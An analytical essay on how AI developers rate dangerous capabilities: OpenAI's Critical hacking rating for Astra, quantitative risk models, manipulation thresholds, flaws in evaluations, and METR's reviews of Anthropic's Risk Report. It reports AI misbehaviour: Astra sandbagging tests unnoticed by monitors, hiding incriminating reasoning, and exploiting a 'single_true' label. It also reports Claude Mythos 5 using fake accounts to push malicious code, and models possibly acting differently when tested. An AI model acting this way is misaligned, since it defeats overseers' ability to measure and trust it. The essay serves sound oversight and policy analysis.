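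The rating is also not a claim that Astra could break into military systems. OpenAI's own strongest evidence came from a browser and an operating system, and when it considered how hacking could cause a catastrophe, it examined three scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars

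None of these involves weapons, early warning or military command. OpenAI may have left them out because it cannot test them, or because it thinks the other scenarios are more likely. Anyone who cites the Critical rating as evidence that AI can hack nuclear forces is making an inference that OpenAI did not make.

But the rating doesn't show that military systems are safe. They also run browsers and operating systems, and a model that can defeat the protections on one hardened product has at least some of the skill needed to defeat those on others.

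### Putting numbers on the risk

A government can't use a threshold to work out how much to spend on defence or how much a new AI model increases the risk. For that, researchers build risk models, which describe step by step how an ability could lead to harm. Chin notes that in AI these risk models often don't include numbers.

In 2025, Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to connect test results to real attacks. They examined more than 12,000 real cyber incidents in which AI had played some part, and used them to describe seven typical attack chains. An attack chain is the series of stages an attacker goes through, from choosing a target to stealing data or doing damage. They then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers.

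An invented example shows why. Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $10,000 for studying the target, $70,000 for building an exploit and $20,000 for staying hidden. An AI that cuts the cost of studying the target by 90 per cent reduces the total only to $91,000, while one that cuts the cost of building the exploit by 90 per cent reduces it to $37,000. Staying hidden then accounts for more than half of the remaining cost, so further progress in building exploits would make little difference. Irregular's small tests suggest that Astra is hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. If so, real attacks on closely watched networks may now be in roughly this position.

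SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, went further in December 2025 and published nine models with numbers in them. They estimate the expected loss from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four things:

*expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per successful attack*

SaferAI asked human experts how each factor would change if AI models did better on two hacking tests, and had language models play experts to produce more estimates. It then used a computer to combine the estimates thousands of times, choosing different values from each range, to show how uncertain the result was. This lets everyone see which assumption matters most. But the experts still had to guess how a test score translates into real attacks, and a language model playing an expert may just repeat what human experts have already written.

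Even modest uncertainty grows quickly in a calculation like this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that exactly 50 groups carry out a certain kind of attack, and that nobody knows the other three factors to better than a factor of ten:

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per group each year | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss per successful attack | £1 million | £10 million |
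| **Expected yearly loss** | **£100,000** | **£100 million** |

Each of the three uncertain factors has a tenfold range, so the result has a thousandfold range, from a minor nuisance to a serious national problem.

The extremes are less likely than the middle, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each tenfold range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, then the result has a 90 per cent chance of falling between roughly £430,000 and £23 million, about a 54-fold range. But the errors may well be related, because experts who underestimate a model's capability will probably set both the number of attacks and the chance of success too low.

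Risk models are more useful for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute size. If a new AI doubled the number of attacks and tripled their chance of success, the expected loss would be six times as high, whether it had been £100,000 or £100 million before. A company could use that to decide whether to release the AI, even if it didn't know the absolute figure.

Wars are much harder to model than crime. Insurers and police have records of thousands of break-ins, but no AI has deliberately started a war. If such a war would kill 10 million people, and its yearly chance were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected toll would be between 100 and 100,000 deaths a year. A comparison wouldn't help much either, because nobody knows how much a better exploit or a more convincing lie would change the chance that a government goes to war.

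### Manipulation

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The threshold was still in use in October 2026, when the Gemini 4 Argon report had about eleven pages on its manipulation assessment and about two on the equivalent one for hacking.

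Of all the thresholds, this one is closest to the claim that a superintelligent AI could deceive people into war. It is also very hard to test, because someone has to judge how large an effect on volunteers would suggest a severe danger elsewhere, and no experiment can settle that.

OpenAI went in the opposite direction. Its first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking. The highest risk level for persuasion described an AI that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, which is roughly what people now call superpersuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. The new framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided to deal with persuasion in other ways, such as setting rules for how its models behave,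 restricting their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

There is a reasonable case for this. Persuasion usually works slowly and people can correct false beliefs, while a successful attack on a power grid does immediate damage. Experiments published since then have mostly found that persuasion has modest effects that fade. OpenAI's safeguards also make sense if the main danger is propaganda aimed at millions of voters.

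OpenAI's approach to persuasion fits the war scenario badly. An AI that misled a president during a missile alert would not be campaigning or lobbying, and a correction published the next day could not undo a nuclear launch. OpenAI could have kept a narrow category for deceiving people who control dangerous systems, although this would have been hard to measure.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra in September 2026 covered biological and chemical risks, hacking and self-improvement, but still not persuasion. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework again, but its August announcement mentioned only monitoring, alignment and security. The company is not entirely free to ignore persuasion, because in 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The others are cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical,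 biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Where ratings can go wrong

A test can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data, as seems to have happened with Astra and some old browser flaws. It can also do so by accidentally revealing information about the answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of Astra inferred the number from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the models' reasoning, and retired the test.

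Ratings can be too low if testers don't give a model the right instructions, tools or permissions. On a set of tasks that involved writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with its standard safeguards and 92 per cent when OpenAI used the version it gives to approved defenders. A tester who had only the public version might have concluded that Astra could hardly write exploits.

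Replacing a test that has become too easy, as OpenAI did with its capture-the-flag puzzles, also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

Most worryingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result does not show that Astra has done so on its own. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitoring depends on.

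The possibility that a model is hiding its abilities weakens low ratings much more than high ones. A model can pretend that it doesn't know how to exploit a flaw, but building a working exploit for a new flaw requires real ability. The Critical rating is therefore fairly solid evidence of ability. A finding that a future model is below Critical might be much weaker evidence, particularly if the model had a reason to seem harmless.

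Tests of a model's behaviour have the same problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code while the AI Security Institute was testing the model. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

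The tests are also limited by their targets. Most leave out the people who would be watching a real network, and no public test can include a classified network. A government could let a model attack a copy of its own command network, perhaps with the developer's help. OpenAI planned to work with government agencies on testing Astra. But the results for any military system would almost certainly be secret, so the public ratings would be the same whether the model had failed or succeeded.

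### Who checks the developers

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, and judged both the results and its own safeguards. An internal safety group advised that the safeguards were good enough to release Astra, and the company's leaders, who had a commercial reason to release it, made the decision. The high rating is more believable than a low one would have been because OpenAI had to spend time and money as a result of it, though companies might also benefit from exaggerating how powerful their models are.

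The nonprofit METR has begun to provide an outside check. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents inside a company could set themselves up to run without permission.

In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued that August. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of misalignment. The *Risk Report* also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent judge of its own safety.

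Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

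If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, that reassurance will weaken as they improve. The review described models from three months before it came out, and Anthropic released more capable ones in November.

The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, which gave the company a good deal of power over the reviewers. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say the process did not change their conclusions.

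METR got much more access for a second review, on the automation of AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July.

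Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find problems. Anthropic came across the test records containing its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR. But neither review assessed whether Anthropic's models could break into military systems or deceive a government. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic's report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, so the company had not written an assessment of those other risks for reviewers to check.
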